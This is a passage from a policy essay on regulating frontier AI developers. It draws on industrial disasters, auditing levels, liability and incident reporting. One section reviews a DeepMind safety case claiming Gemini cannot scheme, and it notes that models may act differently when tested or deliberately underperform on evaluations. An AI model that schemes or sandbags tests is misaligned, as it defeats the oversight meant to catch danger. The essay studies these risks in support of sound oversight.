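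Frontier AI developers have little of this. None of the laboratories is much more than a decade old, the field has no mature safety standard, and a new model can have abilities that its predecessors lacked. Unlike aircraft parts, models may also behave differently when they are being tested.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) think people exaggerate how unusual AI is. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes "unlearned lessons" from disasters including Chernobyl, Challenger and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. Organisations underestimated risks, rewarded growth over safety, constantly rushed and suppressed bad news. They also assumed that sound components would make a safe system, and blamed operators when it failed. Kroll and colleagues see the same habits in AI companies, which often treat a model's benchmark scores as evidence of safety even though harm depends on how people use the model and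 what it is connected to.

Their best example of good practice comes from the technology industry itself. Large internet companies keep their services running with a method called site reliability engineering. Managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. If a service exceeds it, engineers can delay new features even when this is costly. The services are very reliable, even though the software changes constantly and nobody can foresee every fault.

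This is good evidence that organisations can control systems they do not fully understand. But outages are obvious, and they happen often enough for engineers to learn from them. A developer may not notice that its model has a dangerous tendency, and it cannot learn to prevent catastrophes by trial and error. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is a potential disaster in itself, and much of their evidence concerns harms that are easier to observe. In one case, healthcare software underestimated how ill Black patients were because it used past spending as a measure of need.

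Process rules are weaker for AI because less is known about how to make it safe. A food inspector can judge a plant's cooking temperature because scientists know what kills *Salmonella*. Nobody knows with similar confidence which safeguards make a frontier model safe, so a developer could faithfully follow the wrong framework.

When a technology is poorly understood, the usual alternatives to process rules are even harder to write. A prescriptive rule would have to name a safeguard that works, and a performance-based rule would need a test that reliably measures the danger. But a government can also restrict a technology it does not understand. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a proposal borrowed from nuclear regulation that would make developers show that certain risks are below limits set in advance. If nobody can measure those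 risks well enough, the proposal amounts to a ban. Uncertainty therefore does not force governments to adopt process rules, and those that do have chosen to let development continue despite it.

### A warning about organisations

The industrial cases strongly suggest that, under process rules for AI, some developers will comply only on paper and some officials will check documents instead of practice. The cases are much weaker evidence that the rules will do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, because they rarely show what would have happened under different rules. Hatz notes the same problem with lessons from nuclear history, where researchers often have a single case and cannot know how events would otherwise have gone.

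Hatz also found that a historical analogy can be a useful warning even when the technologies differ greatly. This applies to the industrial failures. At Boeing's factory, nobody recorded the opening of a door plug. The causes included confusing instructions, inexperienced workers and weak supervision, which have little to do with the physics of flight and could all occur at an AI company. Anyone who dismisses the comparison because AI is a new technology has to explain why its developers would avoid these ordinary problems.

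### A well-run developer with an unsafe model

Some AI safety researchers object to audits, impact assessments and similar tools for a different reason. A developer could have honest managers, independent auditors and a thorough safety process, and still build a dangerous model because nobody knows how to make it safe. A good assessment of its management would then be falsely reassuring. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases on related grounds. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

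Brundage and colleagues partly concede this objection, acknowledging that even a years-long audit with full access to a company's models and staff could miss unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make models pursue the intended aims.

Testing the model directly also has problems, as an external review of a Google DeepMind safety case illustrates. DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend). DeepMind said a model would need two things to cause such harm: stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, a basic understanding of what it is and how people are using it. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked both.

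*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) assesses DeepMind's argument that Gemini was unable to scheme. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They found that nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one task, which required the model to realise it needed to change a configuration file. A model might also fail because it was bad at using the tools or deliberately underperforming. The reviewers considered the results moderate evidence that Gemini did not reliably show the behaviours tested, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

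The reviewers also questioned whether causing severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Knight's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and both incidents were accidents. Still, the CrowdStrike outage is a good reason to doubt that ordinary oversight would always catch a harmful change made on purpose by a person or a model.

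The reviewers' broader criticism was that DeepMind had relied only on product tests. Other safety-critical industries also expect evidence about how a company develops and controls its products. Feakins and colleagues make the same point about aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development. Passing a final test is only part of the evidence. DeepMind's case lacked information that testing Gemini could not have provided. It covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It also did not explain in practical terms how people would oversee the model.

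DeepMind had published its argument and tests and pointed out several of the weaknesses itself. The reviewers had little contact with the company and did not know whether the safety case had influenced a decision to deploy the model. If it was only a research exercise, some of their criticisms are less serious.

Both sides have a good point, because good management cannot make up for missing scientific knowledge, and a company with good test results may still use its model carelessly. An organisational audit can show whether the company would stop if a test went badly, which is worth knowing even when the tests are poor. But passing the audit does not prove that the model is safe.

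### Auditors the developer does not choose

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for taking the choice of auditor away from the company. Brundage and colleagues also worry about auditors competing for work from the firms they judge, and they want progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors. They mention insurers, industry levies and funds run by regulators, but do not recommend one. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate audits, though some have excluded AI-related harm from their policies. A central fund seems a better place to start, since Gujarat's reforms used one.

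An independent auditor who sees very little will not help much. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, and their dates for the two highest levels depend on substantial early investment.

| Level | Length and access | What it could still miss | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
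|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months, with queries to the model and limited internal information | Deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 | Available |
| AAL-2 | At least several months, with staff interviews, decision records and some access to the model's workings | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
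| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to models, staff and decisions | Extremely sophisticated deception and unknown technical weaknesses | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with tamper-evident records, several audit teams and surprise inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The industrial cases suggest that AAL-1 is too weak for any company whose models might cause a catastrophe. An auditor at AAL-1 takes most of the company's statements on trust, and would probably have accepted Boeing's description of MCAS as an addition to an existing system. At AAL-2, auditors interview staff and compare written policy with what people do. Those checks might have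 revealed that Boeing's production workers could not explain its safety management system, or that many of the Nimrod's hazards were still open.

Even at $1 million, an AAL-2 audit would cost no more than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the companies that California classifies as large developers. A shortage of qualified auditors may be a bigger obstacle, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people outside the companies work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain business from the proposal. This is a reason to examine its details carefully, although the evidence from Gujarat is independent of the paper.

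Auditors also need to judge a company against more than its own promises, which may be weak. Brundage and colleagues want them to apply outside standards and good industry practice as well.

### Limits that do not depend on the developer's estimate

The best support for fixed limits comes from banking, where a minimum leverage ratio keeps some capital in place even if a bank's estimates of risk are far too low. An AI rule could similarly require certain safeguards before a developer releases, or continues training, a model that has shown a specified dangerous ability. The developer could not then raise the threshold as its model got close to it.

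The comparison is imperfect because a bank's capital is much easier to measure than a model's abilities. A limit on the computing power used for training would be easier to enforce, but Brundage and colleagues warn that the amount used in initial training has become a less reliable guide to a model's abilities. Developers now also improve models through later training and by letting them use more computation on each answer. A limit would sometimes restrict a harmless model and miss a dangerous one, so it would work best as a backstop to other rules.

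### Liability

Liability gives a company a reason to look for risks that no regulator has noticed. In the United States, following industry custom does not always protect a company from a negligence claim. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly did without one. A radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a court could fault an AI developer for omitting a cheap safeguard that its competitors also omitted.

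The industrial cases support liability only up to a point. The prospect of enormous losses did not make BP careful enough before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, and the MMA railway became insolvent after the Lac-Mégantic derailment. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident, but Kierans and colleagues point out that this does not limit the damage. An AI developer can likewise lose no more than it owns, so liability should work better for moderate harms than for the catastrophes that most worry regulators.

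### Incident reports and protected dissent

Offshore drilling supports the case for better incident reporting, because its regulator received reports of only the worst incidents. Barkett and colleagues recommend an AI version of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which people can report hazards anonymously and without blame. A proposal that Hatz reviews would have AI developers decide beforehand which events they must report. The list would be safer if a regulator made it, since a company could leave out the kinds of incident it found most embarrassing. The regulator would also need people to analyse the reports, as the FAA's experience with Boeing's removal procedure showed.

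The Challenger and 737 MAX cases both support protecting employees who disagree. In each case someone raised the right concern, and the main problem was that it did not change the decision. Barkett and colleagues want companies to record safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them to someone outside the management chain responsible for the schedule. They would also require positive evidence of safety before each stage of a model's release, so that objectors do not have to prove the model dangerous.

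Appointing an official critic is unlikely to be enough. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not authentic or colleagues saw it as a formality. They argue that critics need information, protection from retaliation and real influence, and that an organisation should agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive. NASA, for example, could have set a minimum launch temperature that managers had no power to waive the night before a launch.
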